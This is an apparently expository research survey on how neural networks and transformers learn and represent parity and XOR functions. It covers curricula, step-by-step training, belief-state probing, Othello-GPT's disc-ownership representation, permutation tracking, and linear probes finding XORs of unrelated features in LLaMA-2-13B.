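| 20 | 0.0000014 | 490 billion | 0.026 (95%) | 1,500 |

Biased inputs are closely related to staircases. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) notes that subtracting each bit's average turns a lone parity into a staircase. In the two-bit example, write x₁ = ½ + c₁ and x₂ = ½ + c₂, where c₁ and c₂ average zero. Then

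x₁x₂ = ¼ + ½c₁ + ½c₂ + c₁c₂

The single-bit terms come from the bias and disappear without it. Such clues can easily occur in the world, since many properties are present much less than half the time.

However, Cornacchia and Mossel found that standard networks could reach zero training loss on strongly biased inputs and still make many errors on uniform ones. Suppose the parity depends on 20 bits, and each bit is +1 with probability 95% in training. Then 99.97% of training strings have five or fewer relevant bits equal to −1. Under uniform inputs, 98% of strings have six or more. The network has learned which bits matter, but it has trained on almost no examples in which many of them are −1.

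### Correlated inputs

A learner can also identify the relevant bits when they vary together. *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (Daniely and Malach, 2020) studied parities of an odd number of bits under an unusual input distribution. Half the examples are drawn uniformly at random. In the other half, all the relevant bits have the same value, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the irrelevant bits remain random.

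Every individual bit is still +1 half the time. When the number of relevant bits is odd and they all agree, their product equals their common value. Each relevant bit therefore matches the label in all of the second half of the data and in 50% of the first half, or 75% overall. Alone, each one now gives about 0.19 bits of information about the label, and much of that is redundant because the relevant bits are often copies of one another.

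Daniely and Malach proved that gradient descent on a network with one hidden layer learns these parities. The first step picks out the relevant bits, and later steps combine them. A linear method would need either the number of features or the size of the weights to grow exponentially with k. The theorem holds only if k grows no faster than the tenth root of n, so it applies to parities of very few bits in very long inputs. *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2022) extends the approach to more general distributions, where the network needs a second step to improve its features.

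This clue reveals more than a bias does because it depends on the hidden set. Someone could find the relevant bits without seeing any labels, by checking which bits tend to agree. The task designer builds this correlation into the data used in the theorem. Properties that matter jointly in natural data may well be correlated for other reasons, and an observer could use that correlation, but it isn't guaranteed to exist.

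### Curricula from biased to uniform data

A curriculum, which presents training examples in a chosen order, can combine the advantages of biased and uniform inputs. Cornacchia and Mossel train a network first on strongly biased strings, from which it can identify the relevant bits, and then on uniform strings, from which it learns how to combine them. For even k, they prove that a network with one hidden layer can learn the parity this way, using computation that grows as a fixed power of n whose exponent does not depend on k. Their experiments used parities of 20 bits among 100 inputs, for which there are about 5 × 10²⁰ possible sets of relevant bits.

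The method works because the same rule applies to both kinds of string. Cornacchia and Mossel also construct targets whose rule differs between the two. In these "Hamming mixtures", the label is the parity of one set of bits when few bits are +1, and the parity of a different set otherwise. Early training on strings with few +1s then reveals the first set but doesn't help with the second. They prove that any curriculum with a fixed number of stages fails on some mixture of this type.

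Their method also needs someone to produce labelled examples with whatever bias the curriculum requires, so a passive observer can't use it. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) removes this requirement by reordering a single data set. A small fraction ρ of its strings are sparse, with relatively few −1s, and the rest are drawn uniformly at random. The learner counts the −1s in each string to find the sparse ones, trains on those first, and then trains on the whole set.

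Reordering the data helps because mixing the sparse strings with the rest weakens the clue. If 1% of the strings in a two-bit parity task are sparse and have the 75% bias from the earlier example, the gap between relevant and irrelevant bits is 0.375 among those strings but only 0.00375 over the whole data set. Detecting the smaller gap takes around 70,000 examples. With the sparse strings alone, about seven would be enough for a rough signal, and that many turn up in about 700 examples.

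Abbe and colleagues prove that the order can matter for larger parities too. If ρ is below 1/n⁴, a network with one hidden layer needs about n steps with the curriculum, but at least about n² steps on the same data in random order. These conditions are extreme. With n = 100, fewer than one string in 100 million would be sparse, and the lower bound for random order assumes noisy gradients and batches of at least about 1/ρ² examples, which is 10¹⁶. They found a similar advantage in experiments with less extreme settings, but they don't have a proof for those.

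This curriculum requires less from a teacher than any of the others. The data must include some sparse examples, but sorting them requires no labels and no knowledge of the hidden set. Something must still cause the learner to train on the sparse strings separately, which ordinary training in random order doesn't do.

### Intermediate steps

A teacher can also break a parity into smaller problems. Seven two-bit XORs compute the parity of eight bits. They can form a chain, in which the first XOR combines the first two bits and each later one combines the previous result with the next bit, or a tree, in which four XORs combine the bits in pairs, two combine those results, and the last gives the answer.

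Labels for these intermediate results make the search far smaller. With 100 input bits, there are about 186 billion possible sets of eight, but only 4,950 pairs. A learner with labels for the first level of the tree can look for each of the four pairs separately.

Language models can produce such steps as a chain of thought, which is text that works towards an answer before stating it. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training a transformer to generate the steps. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the transformer to match correct steps. Reinforcement learning (RL) has the transformer generate its own attempt, then adjusts the transformer to increase a reward.

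Whether the transformer learns the steps together or one by one depends on the feedback for each step:

| Training method | Feedback for a later step | Result for parity |
|---|---|---|
| SFT with teacher forcing | Earlier steps are replaced with the correct ones | All steps together |
| SFT without teacher forcing | The model's own earlier steps, but labels from the correct chain | One step at a time |
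| RL with a reward for each step | The reward depends on the model's own previous step | All steps together |
| RL with a reward for the final answer only | None for the individual steps | Very little signal |

Consider a chain whose first step computes x₁x₂ and whose second multiplies the result by x₃. A model that hasn't learned the first step generates a random value r instead. The second label in the correct chain is x₁x₂x₃, which is unrelated to r·x₃, so SFT without teacher forcing can't yet teach the second step. Under a step-by-step reward, r·x₃ is the correct continuation of r, so the model can learn the second step even when the first is wrong.

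For the tree version, Lyu and colleagues prove that RL with step rewards needs one gradient update, while SFT without teacher forcing needs one update per level. They credit Kim and Suzuki (2025) with an earlier proof that one update is enough with teacher forcing. So the choice between RL and SFT doesn't by itself determine whether the levels are learned together or in sequence.

The proofs use a one-layer transformer with a lot of built-in help. A mask, standing in for pretraining, restricts each step to the results of the previous level. The activation function is chosen to compute the XOR of two bits. When attention is split equally between the bits, their average is +1 or −1 if they agree and 0 if they differ, and the function converts that average into the XOR. The transformer therefore only has to learn where to attend. The inputs are uniform, as in the hardness theorems, so the advantage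 comes entirely from the feedback on intermediate steps.

In *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning*, Bu, Huang and colleagues (2026) study a model that can already carry out each XOR but chooses the bits at random. With 100 inputs, its chance of generating the right chain for a five-bit parity is roughly one in 10¹², because it makes five choices among about 100 positions and must also choose when to stop. A direct search by trial and error would almost never succeed.

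Bu and colleagues' remedy is to train on short chains first, or to supply most of a correct chain as a hint and gradually remove it. Each stage then makes success only about 100 times rarer than the one before. If a stage takes around 100² samples, five stages take about 50,000. They prove, under their assumptions, that the total amount of training needed grows polynomially with chain length, compared with exponentially for direct training. The short chains correspond to x₁, x₁x₂, x₁x₂x₃ and so on, the terms of a staircase presented one after another.

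Step labels, step rewards and hints all require a person who knows the relevant bits or a checker that uses them. An observer would have the same advantage only if the data included the intermediate results, as it does when people write out their working.

### Learning from a partly trained network

The teacher can also be another network. In distillation, a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. Some versions use checkpoints, which are copies of the teacher saved during its training, instead of only the finished teacher. Panigrahi and colleagues studied this as an implicit curriculum in 2025, and Bu and colleagues list that study among the theoretical guarantees for curricula on parity.

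A network's hidden progress suggests why a checkpoint could help a student even when the checkpoint's accuracy is still close to chance. For a ReLU unit without a bias, the output's correlation with any input bit is exactly half the weight for that bit. In the earlier example of a two-bit parity among 51 inputs, this correlation after one gradient step is 0.528 for each relevant bit and just under 0.500 for an irrelevant one. A student that copies this output can detect the difference from averages over single bits, although the true label is uncorrelated with all of them.

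The finished teacher is less useful here. If it computes the parity perfectly and outputs only the answer, the student faces the original problem again. The checkpoints contain the partial clues, but only because the teacher has already trained long enough to find the relevant bits.

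## Sequence models trained on worlds with a hidden XOR

In the experiments so far, every training example came with a label, and the label was a parity or contained one. Language models train without such labels. They learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it, and nothing in the data describes the process that produced the text. To reproduce this situation on a small scale, researchers design a process that contains an XOR, train a network only on its output, and compare the network's activations with the true state of the process.

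### The random-random-XOR process

*Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* describes a simple process of this kind. It produces two random bits, then their XOR, and repeats with two new random bits. The groups 101, 000 and 110 would appear as 101000110, with nothing to mark where each group begins.

Any two bits in the sequence are independent, so an observer has to combine at least three to find any pattern. Someone who knows where the groups begin can predict every third bit with certainty but can only guess the others. This leaves an average uncertainty of 2/3 bit per token, compared with 1 bit for someone who misses the XOR.

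An observer who joins partway through also has to work out which of three possible positions the groups start from. Every group contains an even number of 1s, so three consecutive bits with an odd number of 1s can't be a group, which rules out one of the three positions. If the bits contain an even number of 1s, the position that would make them a group becomes twice as likely relative to the others. The table follows an ideal observer who starts at the beginning of a group but doesn't know it.

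| Bits so far | Chance that a new group comes next | Chance that the second random bit comes next | Chance that the XOR comes next | Chance that the next bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 101 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/8 |
| 1010 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 10100 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In this example, five bits are enough for an observer to work out its place in the cycle, but it can take much longer. A run of 0s is never enough, because any three consecutive bits in the run could be a group. After ten bits, an ideal observer knows its place about 69% of the time.

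The observer has to keep track of five probabilities, one for each hidden state of the process:

- a new group is about to begin
- the group's first bit was 0, and the second comes next
- the group's first bit was 1, and the second comes next
- the XOR comes next and will be 0
- the XOR comes next and will be 1

These five probabilities make up the observer's belief state. There are 36 possible belief states but only 11 different predictions for the next bit. For example, an observer who is sure that a new group is about to begin gives the next bit a 50% chance of being 1, and so does an observer who is sure that the group's first bit was 1. After seeing that bit, the first observer still gives 50% for the following one, while the second can predict it with certainty.

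A network should learn this XOR easily, because a window of ten bits contains at most 45 pairs, and the XOR of the last two bits matches the next bit two thirds of the time. How the network represents the XOR is a more interesting question.

### Belief states in the residual stream

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small transformer with four layers and a window of ten tokens on this process. They then looked for the belief states in its residual stream, which is each token's list of 64 activations, to which every layer adds its output. To do this, they fitted a linear function from these activations to the five true probabilities.

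This tests for XOR as well as for belief, because the probability that the XOR comes next and will be 1 depends on the XOR of the last two bits, which no linear function of the bits can compute.

The linear function failed at every individual layer, including the final one, but succeeded when Shai and colleagues joined the activations from all the layers into one list. They compared the distances between pairs of true belief states with the distances between the recovered ones and found an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match. Differences in next-token predictions explained the recovered distances much less well, with an R² of 0.31. So the activations distinguished between situations that call for the same prediction now but different predictions later.

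The final layer can lose these distinctions because it only has to produce the next prediction. In a second process, Mess3, each belief state gives a different prediction, and the researchers could read the belief states from the final layer.

Joining the layers makes the test easier to pass. The probe can combine quantities that the network calculates in different layers, so its success doesn't show that the whole belief state is linearly readable from any single layer. Still, a network can predict this process perfectly without having linearly readable belief states. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand as an example.

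The 2024 study also didn't test whether the network uses the belief states. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) interprets attention as the mechanism that builds them, by moving information between tokens. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether the network uses them, with transformers trained on two simulated agents that respond to each other. A linear probe recovered each agent's belief state with an R² of at least 0.992. When the researchers replaced the activations for one agent's belief state with those for a different history, the predictions moved about 98% of the way to what the new belief state implied. The intervention worked in most of the results they present, but they report that they couldn't steer every process effectively. They also didn't test the random-random-XOR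 process.

### When networks drop joint information

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) studied processes with several hidden parts. A network can represent its beliefs about all the parts together, or it can keep a separate belief about each one, which takes far fewer dimensions. They found that transformers tend to keep separate beliefs, which could lead a network to miss an XOR, at least for a time.

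With two hidden bits, a and b, each written as +1 or −1, a full description of an observer's beliefs needs three numbers: the average of a, the average of b, and the average of the product ab, which is the expected parity. Separate beliefs about each bit keep only the first two and treat the bits as independent. If an observer knows only that the bits match, the averages of a and b are both 0, and the average of ab is 1. Separate beliefs would give ab an average of 0 and lose everything the observer knows.

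The transformers in the experiment were trained on tokens that each combined the outputs of five processes, though nothing in the tokens indicated this. Joint beliefs about all five processes would vary in 242 dimensions, while separate beliefs about each would vary in only 10 in total. When the processes were independent, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, so the networks had learned the smaller representation, which loses no information in this case.

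Shai and colleagues then replaced a fraction of the tokens with random ones. A genuine token is informative about all five processes and a random one about none, so an observer who can't tell them apart ends up with correlated beliefs about the processes. Keeping a separate belief about each process therefore makes predictions worse. The networks still learned separate beliefs within a few hundred training steps at every noise level. With heavy noise, they later expanded their representations into more dimensions and recovered the lost information, but with 20% noise they stayed close to the lower-dimensional representation throughout training.

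This is good evidence that transformers learn about parts before they learn how the parts are correlated, but weaker evidence that they permanently miss anything. The count of dimensions excludes the last 5% of the variation, which could include some joint information, and learning the correlations helps less at low noise levels. This tendency cannot appear in the random-random-XOR process, because its individual bits contain nothing to learn first.

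### Disc colour in Othello

In Othello, black and white take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and each move turns over any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line between two of the player's own. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a transformer trained to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without any description of the board or the rules. A nonlinear probe could recover the state of each square from the network's activations, but linear probes did poorly. This suggested that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

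Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler explanation. The probes had been looking for black and white discs, while the network represented discs as belonging to the current player ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). Black plays the odd-numbered moves, so colour is the XOR of ownership and whose turn it is:

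| Move number | Owner of the disc | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Odd | Mine | Black |
| Odd | Theirs | White |
| Even | Mine | White |
| Even | Theirs | Black |

They trained probes on the same network with both sets of labels. These are the accuracies at the best layer, over all squares:

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
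| Linear | Mine, theirs, empty | 99.6% |

The nonlinear probe succeeded on colour because it could compute the XOR itself.

The linear colour probe's 75% is only slightly better than the 73% or so that a probe would score by recognising every empty square and guessing the colour of every disc at random. That baseline is high because about 47% of the squares are empty on average over a full game. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated the measurement and got 74.5% for colour and 98.6% for ownership. It also calculated how accurately the board could be predicted from where the discs had been placed, ignoring all later flips. The linear colour probe did worse than this prediction, whereas the ownership probe closed 92% of the gap between it and a perfect score.

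If Othello-GPT's activations contained only ownership and turn, the best linear classifier could still correctly label 75% of the discs and about 87% of all squares. The 75% figure is the usual limit for a balanced XOR. But probe training usually minimises cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. On a balanced XOR, the linear probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives each answer a probability of 50%. A trained probe can therefore have near-chance accuracy even though a better linear classifier exists.

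Colour counts as an XOR that the network leaves out only if the turn is linearly readable. The evidence for this is indirect. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads, the units that select which earlier tokens to use, that attended only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's, so those heads must distinguish odd from even positions. A GPT-type network also adds a learned vector for each position to its input. With about 60 positions and 512 dimensions, some linear direction will almost certainly separate the odd positions from the even ones. The turn is therefore very likely to be readable near the input, but this doesn't show that it stays readable in the later layers, where the ownership probes work best.

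If it is, Othello-GPT represents two features linearly and doesn't represent their XOR, even though the XOR is an ordinary feature, the colour of a disc. The obvious reason is that predicting legal moves doesn't require it, since the rules are the same for both players once the discs are labelled as mine and theirs.

The network can form some XORs, however. Ownership is the XOR of colour and turn, just as colour is the XOR of ownership and turn. Before any flips, a disc belongs to the current player if the move that placed it and the current move are both odd-numbered or both even-numbered, so the network has to combine these two parities to represent ownership.

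The model also uses the result to predict moves. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "theirs" direction to the activations to change a disc's owner in the model's representation of the board, then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the change to 0.10 with it.

Later work has reproduced the main finding in other models. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a study that found linear board representations even in transformers with one layer and one attention head. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board.

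### Parity in permutation tracking

A disc changes colour each time a player flips it, so its colour depends on whether the number of flips is odd or even. But a network doesn't have to count the flips, because the disc always belongs to whoever placed or captured it last. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) separates tasks like this, in which new values overwrite old ones, from harder kinds of state tracking. Parity is one of the harder kinds, because every earlier change still affects the answer.

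In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied a task that contains a parity of this kind. The network reads a sequence of instructions for rearranging three or five objects and gives their order after each step. Any rearrangement, or permutation, can be made by a series of swaps, and its parity is odd if the number of swaps is odd. For example, changing ABC to BCA takes two swaps, so it is even. The parity of the whole sequence of rearrangements is the XOR of the parities of its steps.

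Parity helps here but doesn't fully determine the order. Three objects have six possible orders, three of each parity, so knowing the parity raises the chance of a correct guess from 1/6 to 1/3. For five objects, it raises the chance from 1/120 to 1/60.

The researchers trained language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on a million series of 100 steps, keeping a tenth of them for analysis. The models learned one of two methods. In the associative method, each layer combines neighbouring stretches of the series, so the stretches double in length from layer to layer, and seven doublings cover 100 steps. In the parity-associative method, the model works out the parity in its early layers and the rest of the answer by a similar process of combination. The evidence for the two methods differs in several ways:

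| Test | Associative method | Parity-associative method |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe for parity | Fails at every layer, or succeeds only at the last | Succeeds from early layers onwards |
| Attention | No heads that pick out odd permutations | Some early heads attend to odd permutations |
| Order of learning | Parity and full order improve together | Parity first, full order later |
| Series longer than in training | Parity and full order fail at the same length | Parity stays correct for longer than the full order |

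A linear probe can read the full order from a model but not its parity, even though the order determines the parity. Suppose the activations for the six orders lie at the corners of a hexagon, with odd and even orders alternating. A straight line can cut off any one corner, so a linear probe can recognise each order, but no straight line separates the three even corners from the three odd ones. In the parity-associative models trained on three objects, the six orders instead formed a triangular prism, with the even orders on one triangular face and the odd orders on the other, so a linear probe could separate them.

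Li and colleagues also tested whether the models used parity. They ran a model on a series of permutations, then changed the first permutation and ran it again. In the second run, they replaced some activations with those from the first and checked whether the original answer returned. In parity-associative models, doing this in the middle layers for part of the series brought back the original answer except for its parity, which stayed wrong. The model had already calculated the parity separately and passed it on. Together with the probes, this is strong evidence that some transformers represent parity separately and rely on it.

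The parity covers up to 100 steps, far beyond the sizes at which networks failed in the sparse parity experiments. The models probably succeeded because they had to give the order after every step, so each series also contained the answers for every shorter sequence of steps. These answers provide the kind of intermediate results that make long parities learnable. Depth also matters. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that no one-layer transformer can compute the parity of inputs of every length, but that four layers are enough under realistic conditions.

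Which method a model learned depended partly on chance, and changing only the order of the training data could change it. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative methods. Pythia models tended to learn the associative method if they had already trained on ordinary text and the parity-associative method if they had not. The researchers could also choose the method through earlier training. Training a model first to predict only the parity led it to the parity-associative method, and training it first on artificial documents in which some permutations tended to appear together always led to the associative method.

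The associative models trained faster and generally performed better on longer series. So a linear representation of parity was neither necessary for the task nor a sign of a better solution. A model without one may still handle parity correctly as part of a larger calculation.

### From small worlds to language models

Because researchers know the rules of these worlds, they can calculate exactly what a perfect predictor would need to represent. One well-tested example is then enough to disprove a general claim. The parity-associative models show that transformers can learn a parity as a feature, and the associative models show that a network doesn't need a linear direction for every parity its task involves.

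Small worlds can't show how common either result is in models trained on real data, because their designers decide how much the XOR matters. In the random-random-XOR process, the XOR is the only pattern, and learning it cuts the prediction error, measured in bits, by a third. An XOR in ordinary text would compete with many easier patterns and might affect very few predictions. Li and colleagues leave open whether language models use either of their methods to follow situations described in natural language.

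*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extends the belief-state work to six openly available language models with up to about 9 billion parameters. Without further training, the models had to infer artificial processes from prompts of 20,000 tokens. Across 40 processes, linear probes recovered the belief states with a best R² of between 0.83 and 0.99, this time from single layers. Changing the activations to represent a different belief state moved the predictions in the expected direction, while inserting a random belief state did not.

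The high R² values exaggerate the result somewhat, because probes also scored surprisingly well on sequences in which each token depended at most on the previous one, although usually less well than on the real process. The interventions may also have worked through the part of the belief state that determines the next token, rather than the part needed only for later predictions. Balcells and colleagues showed that this second part affected later layers, but could not show that it affected later predictions.

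They chose processes that the models could already predict well, and the random-random-XOR process was not among them. Their results show that general-purpose models can track hidden states in a new process, but not whether they would do so when the only pattern is an XOR.

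## Linear probes for XORs of unrelated features in language models

The main evidence of XORs inside a general-purpose language model came from research on how to tell from a model's activations whether a statement is true. Researchers can train a probe for truth on labelled statements, but the labels cover only what people already know. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues published contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that needs no labels. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind found that CCS could detect an irrelevant word instead of the truth. One of the DeepMind researchers suggested that this happened because the model contained an XOR, and Marks (2024) tested that explanation in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*

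### A truth probe that detected an irrelevant word

CCS completes each question in two ways. For a film review, the text x⁺ ends by calling the review positive and x⁻ ends by calling it negative, so one of the two is true. The method runs both texts through the model. It then subtracts the average activations of all the "positive" texts from each positive text's activations, does the same for the "negative" texts, and rescales the results. This should prevent a probe from detecting which ending a text has.

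The linear probe gives each text a number p between 0 and 1, and training minimises

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is small when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second term rules out answering ½ every time. The method's prediction for the question is the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻).

Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" to the end of both texts for a random half of the reviews, and "Shed" for the other half. They used activations from layer 30 of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers. The predictions matched the sentiment of the reviews well with the original texts, but only 50% of the time with the extra words. The researchers trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their starting weights, and a substantial number of them distinguished "Banana" from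 "Shed" with 100% accuracy.

Marks objected in an online discussion that this looked impossible. A probe that detects "Banana" gives the same number to both texts in a pair, so the two numbers can't add up to 1. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the DeepMind paper, replied that the probe had learned the XOR of two features: whether the text contains "Banana" and whether its ending is the negative one. The table compares the two probes.

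| Extra word | "Banana" probe: p(x⁺), p(x⁻) | Loss | XOR probe: p(x⁺), p(x⁻) | Loss | Prediction of the XOR probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 1, 1 | 2 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shed | 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |

The XOR probe has a perfect loss, and its prediction depends only on the extra word. (The discussion often calls the second feature "true" or "false", but it refers to the ending, not to whether the completed statement is correct.)

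Farquhar and colleagues prove that the same construction works for any yes-or-no property of the questions. They note that the theorem doesn't show a linear probe can compute the required function from a model's activations. For "Banana", a linear probe can do so only if the activations contain an XOR direction, meaning one from which the probe can read the XOR.

A second method in the same experiment supports this explanation without using the CCS loss. It subtracts the activations for x⁻ from those for x⁺ and finds the top principal component, the direction in which these differences vary most. Both texts in a pair contain the same extra word, so any part of the activations that depends only on that word cancels out in the subtraction. This method still distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" with high accuracy. The effect of the ending on the activations must therefore have depended on the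 extra word, and for two binary features, any such dependence is an XOR term.

Removing every XOR that involves the ending would not fix CCS. As Shah pointed out, the intended answer is also an XOR, because whether a completed text is true depends on the review's sentiment and the ending together.

Some of the other XORs in these experiments have an ordinary meaning. In one experiment, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may only have detected whether her word and the final word were the same, which is an XOR. Information about repeated words is obviously useful to a language model, unlike the XOR of "Banana" and a negative ending.

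### Marks's claim

Shah said the model represented the XOR in the case studied. He guessed that XORs would turn up in other natural contexts, but called this speculation, and he explicitly did not claim it for arbitrary features.

Marks tested a stronger claim, which he called the representation of arbitrary XORs. Its strongest form is that whenever a language model linearly represents two features a and b, it also linearly represents a⊕b, even when there is no reason to compute it. He expected to refute the claim, partly because it seemed to imply that linear probes would fail on new kinds of data.

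He used a deliberately weak definition of "linearly represents", requiring only that some linear probe can classify the feature accurately from the activations. Normally he would also require the model to use the probe's direction in its own calculations. Under the weak definition, a model can represent a feature that plays no part in its processing, as long as the feature matches another one throughout the data. His results therefore don't show that the model uses any of the XORs.

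Under the strongest form of the claim, a model that represents a⊕b and c must also represent a⊕b⊕c, and so on for every larger combination. Marks pointed out that N features have about 2ᴺ such combinations. A reader of his post then proved that no model can linearly represent all of them once N is large enough.

The proof uses a table of +1s and −1s with a row for each combination of feature values and a column for each XOR. If a linear probe can read every XOR perfectly, the activations and probes together reproduce the signs of the whole table. A theorem by Jürgen Forster states that this takes at least as many dimensions as the number of rows divided by the table's spectral norm, which is the most that the table, treated as a matrix, can stretch a vector. The table has 2ᴺ rows. Its columns are orthogonal, because different parities are uncorrelated, and this makes the norm 2^(N/2). The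 activations therefore need at least about

2ᴺ / 2^(N/2) = 2^(N/2)

dimensions. The model that Marks tested has 5,120, which is enough for at most 24 independent features. With 25, at least one of their XORs can't be perfectly readable. A language model surely represents more than 25 features, so the claim can hold only for some combinations, perhaps just for pairs, or only approximately.

### The experiment with Alice and Bob

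Marks used roughly 1,500 simple statements about the locations of cities, together with their negations. He added "Alice:" to the beginning of half the statements and their negations, and "Bob:" to the rest. This gave him three features to combine: whether the text begins with "Alice", whether it contains "not", and whether the statement is true.

| Statement | Alice | Not | True | Alice⊕not | Alice⊕true | Not⊕true |
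|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob: The city of Calgary is in Canada. | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bob: The city of Chicago is not in the United States. | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Alice: The city of Bangkok is in Thailand. | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Alice: The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela. | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

He ran the statements through LLaMA-2-13B, a language model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, and collected the activations from layer 14 at the final token, which was always a full stop. He trained the probes on 80% of the data, about 2,400 statements, and tested them on the other 600 or so. A linear probe with 5,120 inputs can fit almost any labels on 2,400 examples, so only the test accuracy is informative.

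In every case Marks checked, he found probes that classified the XORs with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. The four combinations of "Alice" and "not" are equally common, so the baseline for their XOR is 75%. With 600 test statements, that figure varies randomly by about 2 percentage points, so luck can't explain a nearly perfect score.

The XOR of "Alice" and "not" is the most surprising of the three because it has no natural meaning. The XOR of "not" and truth is much less surprising, because it is 1 exactly when the city is in the country named, which a model would have to work out before it could judge the statement. Truth is itself the XOR of that fact and "not".

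Shah suggested that a model might have a general use for XORs with "not", since negation reverses the meaning of a statement. In a version of the experiment without negation, each input was random text generated by LLaMA-13B, followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". Linear probes could also read the XOR of the two added words. Moving "Alice" or "Bob" to the end of the statement and reading the activations at that word did not change the results.

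### Removing the effect of negation

Marks also repeated the probing after subtracting the average activation of the negated statements from the activation of each one, and doing the same for the statements without "not". CCS uses this step to remove the effect of the ending.

Suppose a is 1 for "Alice" and b is 1 for "not", and the activations contain only separate directions u and v for these features, so each statement's activations are au + bv. The average is ½u + v for negated statements and ½u for the others. Subtracting these averages leaves (a − ½)u in both groups. This removes all information about "not", and what remains matches the XOR only 50% of the time, down from a baseline of 75% before the subtraction.

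This step does not remove an XOR direction. Half of the statements in each group begin with "Alice", so the XOR averages ½ in both groups, and subtracting the average only shifts it by a constant.

As expected, probes could no longer classify "not" accurately, but they could still classify the XOR of "Alice" and "not", and the XOR of "not" and truth, with good accuracy. This is stronger evidence than the original scores because it rules out the "a or b" shortcut. It also shows how an XOR could remain after the normalisation step in CCS.

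### Where the XOR appears among the principal components

The XOR had a much smaller effect on the activations than either of its parts. Marks plotted the activations along their principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. "Not" appeared on the first component and "Alice" on the third, while their XOR was visible only from about the sixth onwards. He called a feature more salient when the activations varied more along its direction.

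This differs from the DeepMind experiment, where the banana XOR dominated the top principal component. But that component describes the differences within pairs of texts, where the separate effect of "Banana" cancels out. The raw activations may well vary more with "Banana" than with the XOR.

### Attempts to reproduce the result

One reader of Marks's post tried a similar test on an unreleased model. The texts came from a random sample of 100,000 Amazon product reviews with "Alice" or "Bob" added, and the XOR combined the name with the sentiment of the review. Probes for the separate features scored above 90%, while probes for the XOR reached at most 75%, depending on the layer. The reader called the result preliminary.

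A probe that read both features perfectly could score 75% without finding their XOR. These probes read the features imperfectly, so their baseline is slightly lower. Suppose a probe reads the name perfectly and the sentiment correctly 90% of the time. The "Alice or positive" shortcut is then right for 90% of the Bob texts and 50% of the Alice texts, or 70% overall. A good XOR probe with the same information about sentiment would reach 90%. The 75% score therefore leaves room for a weak XOR signal, but one much weaker than the signal in LLaMA-2-13B.

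The failure may come from the model or from the data. Product reviews are longer and more varied than statements about cities, and another reader suggested that the effect might depend on short, uniform texts. If the result is correct, it is a counterexample to the claim that models linearly represent XORs of arbitrary features, since that model linearly represents both features but their XOR only weakly, if at all.

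Other readers looked for XORs in Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters, less than a hundredth the size of LLaMA-2-13B. One reported that the probe's accuracy exceeded 75% only in the last layer and only at one point in training, after 16,000 steps. A modified version of Marks's code, *geometry of truth*, adds support for tracking the effect as Pythia models train.

A score above the baseline is weak evidence when it is the best of many. If the true accuracy were 75% in 100 independent tests of 600 examples each, the highest score would typically be about 79%. The Pythia result therefore gives little reason to think that small models represent these XORs.

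### Dependence between training and test data

Some of the probe accuracies in Marks's post were well below the 50% expected from guessing. They came from a control experiment on a copy of LLaMA-2-13B with shuffled weights. After a reader questioned them, participants in the discussion traced the problem to how he had divided the data.

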